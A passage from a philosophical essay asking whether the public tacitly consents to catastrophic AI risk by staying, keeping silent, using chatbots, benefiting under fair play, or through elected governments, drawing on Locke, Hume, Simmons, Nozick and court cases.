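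This would be better evidence of acceptance than people's staying where they are, but not evidence that each of them had consented. Someone who votes for a moratorium and loses is still in danger. Locke, as Dietrich reads him, thought that a majority decision binds only people who have each agreed in advance to decide by majority. A moratorium would also be imposed on people who opposed it, including patients who hope AI will find them a cure. Dietrich notes a similar difficulty with secession, since a majority that leaves takes with it a minority that wanted to stay.

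It also matters who can call the halt. Hume pointed out that a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million in the English Revolution of 1688. He did not doubt that most of the ten million willingly acquiesced, but he denied that they had been given a choice. Most people would have no more say if a few hundred legislators, or six company heads, decided against a moratorium.

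Dietrich's theory offers defenders of AI development one reply. He imagines a socialist who wants to found a socialist society but finds nobody to join him. His state offers him every exit compatible with other people's freedom, and he stays. Dietrich counts this as tacit consent, because the socialist may not force others into his project. A defender could say that an opponent of AI is in the same position, since she wants a world where nobody builds it and other people do not want to live in that world.

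But the socialist needs other people's cooperation to live as he wishes, whereas someone who objects to the risk asks others only not to endanger her. On the Lockean view that Dietrich defends, people's natural freedom does not include the freedom to seriously harm others. It is disputed whether it includes the freedom to expose them to a chance of extinction. A defender of tacit consent who assumes that it does is assuming that developers don't need her consent, and so doesn't need to claim that she consented by staying.

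The lack of an exit does not by itself show that developers wrong people. Suppose a space agency tries to deflect an asteroid heading for the earth, with a slight chance of making the impact worse. Nobody can opt out, yet the agency may well be right to go ahead. Hume made a similar point about governments. He thought a prince whose subjects were emigrating in large numbers could reasonably forbid them to leave and still keep their allegiance, even though their staying would no longer be a free choice. In his view, people had to obey their government because society could not otherwise survive. AI developers cannot easily make the same argument, since societies have so far survived without advanced AI. They would have to identify a danger, like the asteroid, that only AI could avert.

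## When does silence count as consent?

People who cannot escape a risk by leaving can still object to it. Writing to a newspaper or a member of parliament is much easier than emigrating, yet most people have never written to either about AI. A defender of AI development could therefore argue that people consent by staying silent, rather than by staying in the country.

Silence can express agreement. A. John Simmons, the critic of consent by residence, gave the best-known account of how it does so in a 1976 paper, "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation", and discussed it again in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagines a chairman, Jones, who announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual time on Thursday. Jones asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. In Simmons's view, the members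 have consented just as much as if they had shouted "aye". Jones gains a right to move the meeting, and the members become obliged to attend.

Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to. The consenter gives this right by knowingly and voluntarily expressing her intention to do so. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of notes on the 1976 paper, explains how he distinguished consenting from promising. People promise mainly to take on an obligation, whereas they consent mainly to authorise what someone else does. AI developers need authorisation because they are creating the danger.

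Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The situation must make it perfectly clear that consent is appropriate, and the person must know this. She must have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and know how to do it. She must be able to tell when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy. Finally, objecting must not have extremely bad consequences for her.

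The requirements about knowledge and timing rule out silence that comes from a misunderstanding, and the other two rule out silence that comes from inability or fear. Jones learns nothing from the board's silence if he tells objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, if the board's traditions require objectors to do a perfect back handspring, or if he is also the local magistrate and puts objectors in prison. But a member who keeps quiet because Jones makes her nervous, or because he might not give her a lift to the station, has still consented.

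On this account, consent is an act, not an attitude. A member who heard the question and said nothing has consented even if she hates Tuesdays, but a member who had left the room has not, even if she likes them. Simmons thinks that many writers since Locke have confused consent with conduct that merely "implies" it, such as conduct showing that a person would have agreed if asked. Such conduct may be good evidence of hypothetical consent, but it does not give anyone a right.

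Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, argues that Simmons's requirements for consent are too strict. Suppose one board member is daydreaming when Jones asks his question. It would be quite normal to tell her afterwards that she consented by not objecting and now has to attend. Edward suggests that people can consent without intending to, as long as they are responsible for giving the sign of consent, and the daydreamer is responsible because she could have paid attention. On this view, silence would count as consent more often, though Jones would still have to ask the question clearly.

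### Wine, beans and kidneys

Under contract law, silence counts as acceptance only in a few exceptional cases. The United Nations convention on international sales, reproduced in a digest of cases by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, provides that silence is not in itself acceptance. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, has the same rule. In its example, a customer asks a wine supplier for his terms for renewing their contract. He sends them and adds that he will assume she has agreed unless he hears from her by the end of November. She finds the terms unacceptable and doesn't reply, and no new contract is formed. UNIDROIT's reason is that the person who makes an offer takes the initiative, so the person who receives it is free to ignore it.

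Silence counts as consent if the parties have agreed that it will, or if they have an established practice of treating it that way. For example, a supplier who has regularly filled a customer's orders without confirming them cannot stay silent about a large order for New Year and then fail to deliver it.

The Idaho Court of Appeals' *Vogt v. Madden* (1985) shows how narrow such exceptions are. Harold Vogt had farmed seventy acres of Bob Madden's land for two years under an agreement to divide any profits equally. By his own account, he told Madden that he planned to grow pinto beans in the third year, and Madden neither objected nor said yes. Madden then leased the land to someone else. A jury awarded Vogt damages for the lost crop, but the appeal court reversed that part of the verdict. It considered three exceptions that American law recognises:

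- a person silently takes services that he could have refused, knowing that the other side expects payment;
- a person intends his silence as acceptance, and the other side has given him reason to think that silence will do;
- earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect him to speak up if he does not accept.

Madden had accepted no services in the third year. Nothing suggested that either man had treated silence as an answer, and in both earlier years they had expressly agreed.

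Contract law does not settle what is morally permissible, but UNIDROIT's reason for the rule also applies to AI development. AI developers created the risk on their own initiative, so they cannot make people's silence count as agreement by announcing that it will. Developers and the public also have no established practice of treating silence as acceptance of a risk to people's lives.

Organ donation is a more promising precedent for the defender, because it concerns people's bodies and a whole population. Under an opt-out scheme, doctors may take a dead person's organs unless she registered an objection. *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (Saunders, 2012) argues that under suitable background conditions, failing to object is itself actual consent, whatever the person's attitude to donation, so such schemes need not rest on a guess about what she wanted. *Tacitly consenting to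 donate one's organs* (Den Hartogh, 2011) gives two prominent conditions, which are close to Simmons's: people must be fully informed of what their silence means, and objecting must place almost no burden on them. It also considers the objection that no government can guarantee that every citizen knows what silence means.

England has tried to meet these conditions. The *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* exempts adults from deemed consent if they had lived in the country for less than a year before they died, or if they could not understand the scheme for a significant period before death. It also lets close relatives show that the dead person would not have consented. Anyone can opt out by adding their name to a register.

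The hardest part of introducing deemed consent for organ donation in England was telling people about it. The new system began in May 2020, and the pandemic forced the government to postpone its information campaign indefinitely. In *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*, McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that on average 58% of the public knew of the change, based on surveys between 2018 and 2022, some of which took place before the system began. The families they interviewed did not regard deemed consent as a genuine choice by the person who had died.

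Jurgen De Wispelaere thinks it also matters what silent people want. In *Tacitly opting out of organ donation* (2011), a reply to Saunders, he proposes that a consent procedure should be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that the sign of consent should match what the person really wants often enough to pass some threshold, such as half the time. English figures allow a rough test. *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation* reports that 39.2% of the population had opted in by September 2021 and 3.3% had opted out, leaving 57.5% who had done neither. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* analyses surveys in which 56% said they were willing to donate and another 25% said they would consider it. If everyone who had opted in was willing, then willing people who had stayed silent made up only about 17% of the population, or three in ten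 of the silent. Silence would meet De Wispelaere's example threshold only if about half of those who said they would consider donating really wanted to donate.

### Has anyone asked about AI?

No developer or government has yet asked the public to accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the public's silence fails Simmons's first condition. A defender might answer that people have had plenty of warning. On Edward's view, someone who ignores years of news about AI might be responsible for her silence, as the daydreamer is for hers. So it matters how many people are aware of the danger.

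The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years. The question does not mention AI, so it does not prompt that answer. The Observatory counts a person as aware if the list includes AI, robots or computers, but not if it says only "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026.

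Each survey covered about 300 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The latest rise is probably too large to be due to chance, but Prolific's users are not a random sample of Americans. The Observatory adds that some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves, and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

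The figure may understate how many people know about the danger, since someone who has heard the warnings may still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid instead. But people can know about the danger without knowing that anyone would treat their silence as agreement. The daydreaming board member missed a question that Jones had put to her clearly at a meeting where her job was to listen, whereas nobody has put such a question to a nurse who skips the technology news, and she has no duty to follow it.

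Silence about AI risk also fails the conditions about time. Governments sometimes hold consultations on particular AI laws, but nobody has set a period in which the public may object to the risk as a whole. People may object whenever they like, so a person who has said nothing so far may only be undecided. Jones can treat silence as an answer because everyone in the room can tell when the time for objecting is over. With AI, the point after which objections come too late may pass without anyone noticing.

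The remaining conditions are easier to satisfy. In a democracy, most people can write a letter or join a march without much trouble, and nobody will imprison them for it. Objecting is harder in countries that punish protest, and an employee of an AI company may have to give up her job to do it. Still, many adults who stay silent could object safely and easily, whereas Hume's peasant stays in his country because he cannot afford to emigrate.

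A government could in theory send every household a letter describing the risk, with a form for objections and a deadline, but it would then have to decide what to do about the people who objected. Simmons's conditions for tacit consent do not require that an objection have any effect, presumably because a chairman who asks for objections will normally reconsider if he gets one. If Jones, the chairman in Simmons's example, intends to hold the meeting on Tuesday whatever anyone says, his question is a formality, and members who see this have no reason to speak. The government's letter would also be a formality if AI development were going to continue whatever people replied.

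### Worried voters with other priorities

The best evidence for the defender concerns people who do know about the danger. The American magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. Most of those who ranked AI that highly must have had other concerns, perhaps their jobs.

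The headline's "don't care" is one explanation. These voters may have weighed the danger against cures and cheaper goods and decided the risk was worth taking. If so, we would expect them to oppose attempts to slow AI. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that in its earlier studies, people aware of the risk often supported strong regulation, such as a government-imposed pause. Its samples are small and may not resemble The Argument's voters, but the finding suggests that many worried people have not accepted the risk.

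Some people may be silent because they are resigned. Someone who thinks nobody can stop AI may see no more point in ranking it as a political issue than in ranking earthquakes. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology news site, accuses AI companies of trying to create an aura of "forced inevitability" around their products. To the extent this is true, the companies cannot cite the silence of people who believed them as evidence of consent.

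Others may think that governments could stop AI but that their own objections would make no difference. They would usually be right, since one letter rarely changes a policy. Hume argued that a person tacitly consents only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice, so their silence is not consent, and neither is the silence of the resigned.

Many of the 27% may also not have meant what they said. People answering a long poll may tick "likely" without thinking about it, or have in mind a danger centuries away. This would explain why they care more about rent. But it would also mean that fewer people knowingly expected a catastrophe and kept quiet, so the defender can't rely on both loose answers and informed acceptance.

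Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. He compares it with the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, people's present indifference is weak evidence of what they will tolerate once they have seen a serious accident. If the first such accident is severe enough, they may have no chance to respond to it.

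The poll doesn't show how many voters fit each explanation. A question about people's top two issues measures how AI compares with their other worries. A voter who puts housing and health care first may well rate AI third, and nobody would say she had agreed to a nuclear war because she left that off her list too. Even if she thinks the gamble is worthwhile, Simmons would say that she approves of it but has not given anyone the right to take it.

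### When some people object

Some people have objected openly. In September 2025 a protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

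In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". TechCentral.ie reports that two colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed his account of the danger. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, but Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Both said the risk is serious, but acknowledging a risk is different from refusing to bear it, and only Coxon clearly objected to what the companies were doing.

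A defender of tacit consent could argue that the signatures and protests show people are able to object, so those who don't object may have chosen not to. One board member's objection does show that the others could have spoken too. But the silent members consent because Jones, the chairman, asked them all and waited for an answer. Most people were never asked the question that the signatories of an open letter answered.

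Whether one person's objection affects the presumed consent of others depends partly on why we took silence for consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. An objection rebuts the presumption for the person who makes it. It can also weaken the presumption for others if it gives us reason to think that they share her view but have not spoken. When a researcher with inside knowledge says that the companies privately fear a catastrophe, he gives us a different reason to doubt that anyone's silence was consent, because people who did not know this could not have been agreeing to it.

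Still, one person's refusal does not cancel another's consent. If a thousand residents of a town knowingly agree to a risky experiment and one refuses, the thousand have still given up their claims, but the experimenters can't say that everyone consented. This causes little difficulty in England, because the 3.3% who opted out of organ donation keep their organs and the scheme continues without them. If the same proportion of the world's eight billion people objected to AI risk, developers would go on endangering all 264 million objectors.

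The problem of paralysis is a good reason to let a collective procedure, such as an election, settle the matter despite objections. But endangering the people who lost the vote would then have to be justified by the fairness and authority of the procedure, not by their consent.

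## Does using AI products mean accepting AI risk?

People who stay in a country or keep silent are mostly carrying on as before, whereas people have to choose to use a chatbot and can stop whenever they like. A defender of AI development may therefore think that use is better evidence of agreement than residence or silence, and many people use these products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the people alive. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*, an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the company's consumer product work, that ChatGPT gained the last 200 million of them in about 60 days.

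A defender of the tacit consent argument can say that people use chatbots because they benefit from them, and that most do so freely. The companies that provide the chatbots also create the danger, using some of the same research and revenue. On this view, someone who accepts the benefit cannot complain about the risk that comes with it, just as a person who buys a cheap house beside an airport has little reason to complain about the noise.

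This argument combines the claim that people consent to the risk by using the products with the claim that users owe something in return for what they gain, whether or not they have consented to anything. The house buyer could be an example of either claim, and Locke's argument about people who enjoy a government's territory is ambiguous in a similar way.

### What a willing user agrees to

In law, a person who has assumed a risk cannot sue over the resulting injury. American lawyers call this doctrine assumption of risk, and English lawyers use the Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who is willing"). The defendant generally has to prove that the injured person knew of the particular risk and freely chose to face it.

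*Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.*, a 1929 New York case, illustrates the doctrine. A young man stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt at a Coney Island amusement park, while other visitors were tumbling about on it. He fell and broke his kneecap. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that he had accepted the risk of falling, but added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden, or so serious that visitors could assume someone had taken precautions against them.

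Both of Cardozo's exceptions are relevant to AI. Most users know that a chatbot may give them a wrong answer, but far fewer have any idea how much risk of catastrophe its maker thinks it is taking. Even those who have heard the warnings might reasonably assume that a government would not let a company sell a product to a billion people if the company were endangering everyone's life.

Knowing about a risk does not amount to accepting it unless the person has a free choice. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer was drilling rock near a crane that swung stones over the workers' heads. He knew this was dangerous but kept working until a stone fell and injured him. The House of Lords held that he had not agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence merely by staying at work. An office worker whose manager tells her to draft reports with a chatbot has even less say over AI development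 than the labourer had over the crane. Many people could be in her position. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that ChatGPT had more than nine million paying business users in February 2026, though it does not say how many of them had to use it.

Even a user who knows about the danger and is under no pressure has not agreed to the company's training later and more dangerous models, which is a different activity from answering her questions. The man at Coney Island chose the ride that hurt him, and he could have avoided the injury by staying off it. The chatbot user chose a product and accepted its terms, which mostly cover what she may do with it and who is liable if it goes wrong. Green remarks that app licences protect the developer rather than the user, and the same is true of these terms. By accepting them, she may have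 given up some complaints about bad advice.

Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* records that OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and released GPT-4 less than four months later. By September 2026 the company was offering GPT-6 Astra. Someone who opened an account in the first week could not have known what would follow. Even if she renewed her consent by using each new model, that consent would cover at most the models available when she used them. The worst dangers may come from models that nobody has built yet, or that a company tests without ever releasing.

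OpenAI lets users decide about one kind of contribution to its later models. Since April 2023, according to Search Engine Journal, they have been able to choose which conversations the company may include in its training data. Users who leave this setting on have arguably agreed to let their conversations help train the next model, but nobody has asked them whether the company should train it.

### Fair play without consent

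The defender's other claim rests on the principle of fair play, which does not depend on consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. The beneficiaries owe this obedience to the other participants because their restraint produced the benefit.

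John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964. He imagined a just and mutually beneficial scheme that works only if nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperating requires some sacrifice, and a person could enjoy the benefits without doing her part. Rawls argued that someone who has accepted the benefits must do her part rather than free-ride on the efforts of others.

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, doubts that the scheme must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines neighbours who keep up their water pressure by agreeing not to water their lawns in the evening. Half of them could break the rule without lowering the pressure, but a neighbour who watered his lawn while the others held back would still treat them unfairly.

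In one respect, fair play gives the defender a better argument than consent does. A person can consent only if she realises that she is giving someone a right, but on Simmons's account she can accept a benefit without knowing that this puts her under an obligation. Not knowing about the obligation would therefore not excuse a user from it.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and start to broadcast music, news and funny stories. There are 364 other adults in the neighbourhood, and a list assigns each of you one day to run the broadcasts. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thought you had no duty to take your turn. In his view, people may not simply give others benefits and then demand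 payment, and the principle does not remove the need for consent.

Simmons replies that the listener in this example has only received the benefit, whereas Rawls wrote about people who accept one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger, the man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit. According to Simmons, a person accepts a benefit if she tries to get it and succeeds, or if she takes it willingly and knowingly.

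To show that acceptance is also different from consent, Simmons describes a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow. The residents vote to dig a well and share the cost. One man angrily refuses to take part, but once the others have dug the well, he goes there every night and carries water home. He never consented to the scheme, but Simmons thinks he owes a share of the work because he has gone out of his way to get its benefits.

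Simmons calls benefits "readily available" if people can easily avoid them, as with the well water, and "open" if people can avoid them only with considerable inconvenience, as with clean streets or national defence. People can accept open benefits too, but only if they know that a cooperative scheme provides them and think they are worth what they must contribute in return.

A chatbot's benefits are readily available, but a user receives them only if she opens it and types a question. She has therefore accepted them much more clearly than most citizens have accepted the protection of an army, so the defender can answer Nozick's objection where users are concerned. It is harder to identify a scheme to which users owe something, and to show that bearing a risk of extinction could be their share of its burdens.

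### Competing companies and their customers

Simmons holds that people are not part of a cooperative scheme if they have no common plan or purpose and are unaware of cooperating. He doubts that even a democratic state qualifies, partly because citizens tend to think of its services as something they buy with their taxes. Many people literally buy AI services. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. A customer who has paid for her bread owes the baker nothing more, and certainly has no duty to him to put up with a faulty oven that might burn down the street. Likewise, paying subscribers do not owe it to AI companies to accept catastrophic risk.

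The other billion or so users pay nothing, so they may be more like the man at the well. But the neighbours shared the work of digging the well, whereas a company offers a free service to win customers. The AI companies are also rivals, and it is hard to see why someone who uses one company's chatbot should owe anything to the others.

The defender might do better to describe the scheme as the whole practice of letting people try new things. Everyone puts up with some danger from other people's inventions and gains from the results, so anyone who took the gains but tried to forbid the dangers would be a free rider. Something like this is plausible for driving, since drivers endanger others about as much as others endanger them.

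However, a chatbot user does not expose an AI company to anything like the danger that the company creates for her. Moreover, on Hart's account, only people who have submitted to a scheme's restrictions can demand that others do the same. An AI company that relied on fair play would have to name the restrictions it had accepted for everyone's benefit, such as shared safety rules. If several companies slowed down under such rules, and one took advantage of this to overtake them, that company would be the free rider.

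### Can a chance of death be a fair share?

Even if there is a suitable scheme, fair play would require users to bear only a fair share of its burdens, not whatever burdens the organisers found convenient. Simmons argues that a fair share is proportionate to the benefit. If most residents love the broadcasts but one barely enjoys them, he might owe an hour at the microphone while the others owe a day and a half.

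Nobody can divide an extinction risk so that those who gain more from AI bear more of it. A founder who has made billions from AI would face the same danger as a schoolboy who asks a chatbot for homework help once a week, or a farmer who has never used one. Simmons recognises that the burdens of some schemes cannot be divided unequally. The participants would then have to make the distribution fair in some other way, for example by paying those who gain least, but no payment could make up for everyone's death.

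A fair share may include a chance of dying. Imagine a fishing village whose families take turns crewing the lifeboat. A man whom the crew has rescued twice refuses to go when his turn comes. He never promised to go, and he might drown, but his neighbours would have good reason to think him unfair. Many people would defend military conscription on similar grounds.

The lifeboat case depends on features that AI development lacks. The crew take turns going out, and each man's danger is part of what it takes to save the others. An AI company does not need its users to be in danger to answer their questions. Today's chatbots would go on working if nobody ever trained a more dangerous successor, although a defender may be right that future progress requires some danger. Owing something for past help is therefore a poor reason for people to bear the risks of the next model. If they owed anything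 for the next model's benefits, they would owe it only after accepting them.

The benefit must also be worth the burden. Nozick suggested that defenders of fair play should require at least this, and *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1987) makes it a condition of its theory. Few people would accept even a 5% chance of death in return for help with writing and searching the web. The exchange looks better if the benefits include cures for fatal diseases, but most users have not received one.

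Some philosophers think that people who owe something for a benefit may choose how to repay it. If so, a user of an AI product could repay with money and still object to the danger. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, replies that fair play sometimes leaves no such choice, partly because people can avoid certain problems of knowledge only by deferring to the law. Even if he is right, a company that decides by itself how much danger is acceptable cannot claim the same deference.

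### People who do not use AI

About 7.1 billion people do not use OpenAI's products in a given week, although some of them use a competitor's. Even if every user had accepted AI risk by using these products, most of humanity would not have. Non-users also benefit indirectly, for instance when a company uses AI to lower its prices. Simmons considers such benefits by imagining a man who grows rich from a cooperative scheme and starts sending his relatives expensive presents. He thinks it absurd to say that the relatives must therefore do their part in the scheme.

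A non-user can enjoy the benefits of AI without accepting its risks. In another of Simmons's examples, residents share the work of keeping their neighbourhood beautiful. A tenant called Willie likes the result but would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than spend his weekends on it. Simmons admits that people would accuse Willie of free riding, but argues that they would be wrong. A travelling salesman who works there all week enjoys the lawns just as much, and nobody would ask him to mow them. The non-user is in Willie's position if she likes cheaper goods but would give them up to be rid of the danger.

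Klosko argues that people can be obliged to contribute to a scheme even if they have not accepted its benefits. He agrees that people should normally decide for themselves whether to join a scheme that can exclude them, such as a well with a locked gate. But a state cannot easily withhold public goods such as defence. If such a good is indispensable to an acceptable life, Klosko thinks we may presume that everyone wants it, and this presumption overrides a person's usual right to choose. She must then help to provide the good, so long as its benefits to her outweigh her burdens and the scheme distributes both fairly. He notes that Nozick's examples all concern "discretionary" goods, which people could easily do without.

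*Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* explains that fair play cannot show that virtually everyone has to obey the law if only those who accept benefits owe anything in return and many people do not want or accept them. Developers who appeal to fair play to justify AI risk face the same difficulty, since they endanger virtually everyone.

Klosko's argument gives them little support at present. It concerns non-excludable goods, and companies can refuse to give someone a chatbot account. Chatbots are also discretionary by his standard. Fry told Kantrowitz that people first came to ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and coding, and now also ask about people, places, health and money. These services are useful, but billions of people manage without them.

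If future AI systems could protect whole populations from pandemics, they would provide a good that Klosko counts as indispensable, and even people who said they did not want the protection might have to help pay for it. But physical security is one of the first goods on his list, so a programme that put everyone's life at risk could hardly qualify by providing security unless it provided more than it took away. Developers would have to show this with evidence about the dangers AI would prevent and those it would create, not with the number of people who use chatbots.

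### What people's use of AI reveals

Some users think the risk is intolerable but use chatbots anyway. This seems inconsistent, and a defender of AI development may suspect that they are not really worried.

Suppose a year of ChatGPT is worth *b* to a user who fears an AI catastrophe, and costs her *c*. Let *L* be the loss she would suffer in a catastrophe, *p* the chance of one if she gives up ChatGPT, and *d* the amount by which her own use raises that chance. Her expected net gain from using it is *b* − *c* − *dL*. She faces the expected loss *pL* whether or not she uses ChatGPT, so it doesn't affect her choice. With more than a billion other users, *d* is close to zero, so she should keep her account whenever *b* is greater than *c*, even if she would gladly give it up to eliminate *p*. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense should make the same choice. We therefore cannot tell from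 their use which of them has accepted the risk.

The defender can fairly object that if everyone reasons like this, their subscriptions together pay for the danger. The example of the neighbours with the sprinklers shows why "it makes no difference" is sometimes a bad excuse. If she had joined a boycott organised by opponents of AI and then secretly used a chatbot, she would be treating the other boycotters unfairly, but the companies would not gain a right to endanger her.

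If someone objects to AI risk but still uses AI products, some people will call her a hypocrite. Perhaps she should be slower to lecture others about supporting AI companies, but that doesn't mean she has given up her own claim not to be endangered. A man who often drives too fast is in a poor position to criticise speeding, but a speeding driver who hits him has still wronged him.

People's use of AI products shows that they value them. Subscribers who pay for themselves presumably think the products are worth at least the price, and people who choose to use the free version think it is worth their time. They can still think that AI is good for them but bad for society, as many people tell pollsters. If governments shut down existing chatbots, they would take something valuable from a great many people. Halting the development of more powerful systems is different, because people could keep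 the products they already use.

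## Can governments accept the risk on behalf of their citizens and of foreigners?

Only governments could halt the development of more powerful AI, and so far none has. A defender of AI development could argue that people have accepted the risk through the officials they elect, even if they never agreed to it individually. Societies deal with most dangers this way. Parliaments set speed limits without asking each pedestrian, knowing that more people die when limits are higher. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination that his city required during an outbreak. The Court thought the city did not need his consent.

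Nuclear power is a closer precedent. In 1978 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the law allowed a new type of reactor at Kalkar. It held that parliament had to make the basic decision for or against nuclear energy, and had done so by passing the Atomic Energy Act. It also held that the law need not guarantee complete safety. Once the operators had taken precautions that made serious harm practically impossible, the court said, all citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty.

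Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) argues that citizens who lose a fair vote should usually accept the result. People disagree about what justice requires, and each tends to favour her own interests without noticing. Giving everyone an equal vote is a way of openly treating them as equals, and someone who defies the result puts her own judgement above everybody else's. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people often need a common policy despite disagreeing about what it should be, and that majority voting respects each person's opinion as much as possible without giving anyone's more weight.

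This seems to fit AI well, since a government overrules some people whether it halts development or lets it continue. If the decision is fair, an opponent of AI who loses should not sabotage a data centre, and a company that loses should not train its models in secret.

### Losing a vote and giving up a claim

Both philosophers are trying to explain why people should obey decisions they did not agree to, and neither claims that the losers have consented. A defender who relies on them is therefore appealing to the authority of a decision rather than to consent, and has to show that a government with the right authority has made such a decision.

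Citizens do not waive their claim against being endangered by voting for a government. Suppose a woman gives her brother power of attorney to invest her savings while she is abroad. He needn't consult her before every purchase, but if he loses everything at a casino, she can still complain that he wronged her. A voter gives her representatives less authority than the woman gives her brother, because she does not choose them alone and may have voted for somebody else.

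Elections also reveal little about voters' views on any single issue, because voters choose between whole programmes. Suppose Party X would let AI development continue, Party Y would halt it, and the parties also differ on taxes and hospitals. Five voters care equally about the three issues, and each votes for the party she agrees with on at least two.

| Voter | Prefers on AI | Prefers on taxes | Prefers on hospitals | Votes for |
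|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | X | Y | X |
| Beth | X | Y | X | X |
| Cara | Y | X | X | X |
| Dina | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Eve | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Party X wins by three votes to two, although three of the five voters wanted to halt AI. A majority opposes each of the party's policies. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real voters care more about some issues than others, so a party can even win with an AI policy that most of its own supporters dislike, if they care more about its other policies.

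The US elections of November 2026 show how hard it is to infer what voters decided from an election result. The Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but that it is unclear what form this will take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But voters worried about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about extinction.

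Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A ballot measure avoids the problem of bundling, and in principle a country could hold one on catastrophic risk. Austria held a similar vote in 1978 on whether a new nuclear power station at Zwentendorf should start operating. Just over half of voters said no, and the station never opened. Steven Boykey Sidley, the Daily Maverick columnist, complains that nobody held a referendum on AI, but admits that he has no idea what the question would be. Unlike the Austrians, who voted on a finished plant of a known design, voters in an AI referendum would be deciding about machines that nobody has built and whose danger nobody can measure.

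### What a majority may not do

Even a clear referendum might not entitle a government to accept the risk. Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority when it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties, because doing so denies the equality that gave its decisions authority. Waldron also believes in rights, but he points out that people disagree about what those rights are, and he would rather have legislators than judges settle the matter. On his view, however, a legislature can have the right to decide and still decide wrongly, so its vote would not prove that the risk was acceptable.

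An extinction risk may not exceed Christiano's limit. Legislators who vote to accept it face the same danger as everyone else, so they do not single anyone out, as they would if they tested a dangerous drug on prisoners. But it is fair to ask people to put up with losing an election partly because they can normally try to win the next one and reverse the policy. A majority that accepts a chance of extinction, or of a permanent loss of human control, risks the minority's future votes as well as its safety.

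In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others. It also rejected the idea that anyone who boards a plane presumably consents to being shot down in such an emergency, calling it an unrealistic fiction.

The airliner case concerned deliberate killing, so it leaves open whether a parliament may expose people to a mere chance of death. The Kalkar judges allowed parliament to impose a risk of disaster, but only if it was so small that engineers could regard disaster as practically impossible. Someone could rely on that ruling if they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion, but not if they think it is 10%.

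### What governments had decided by December 2026

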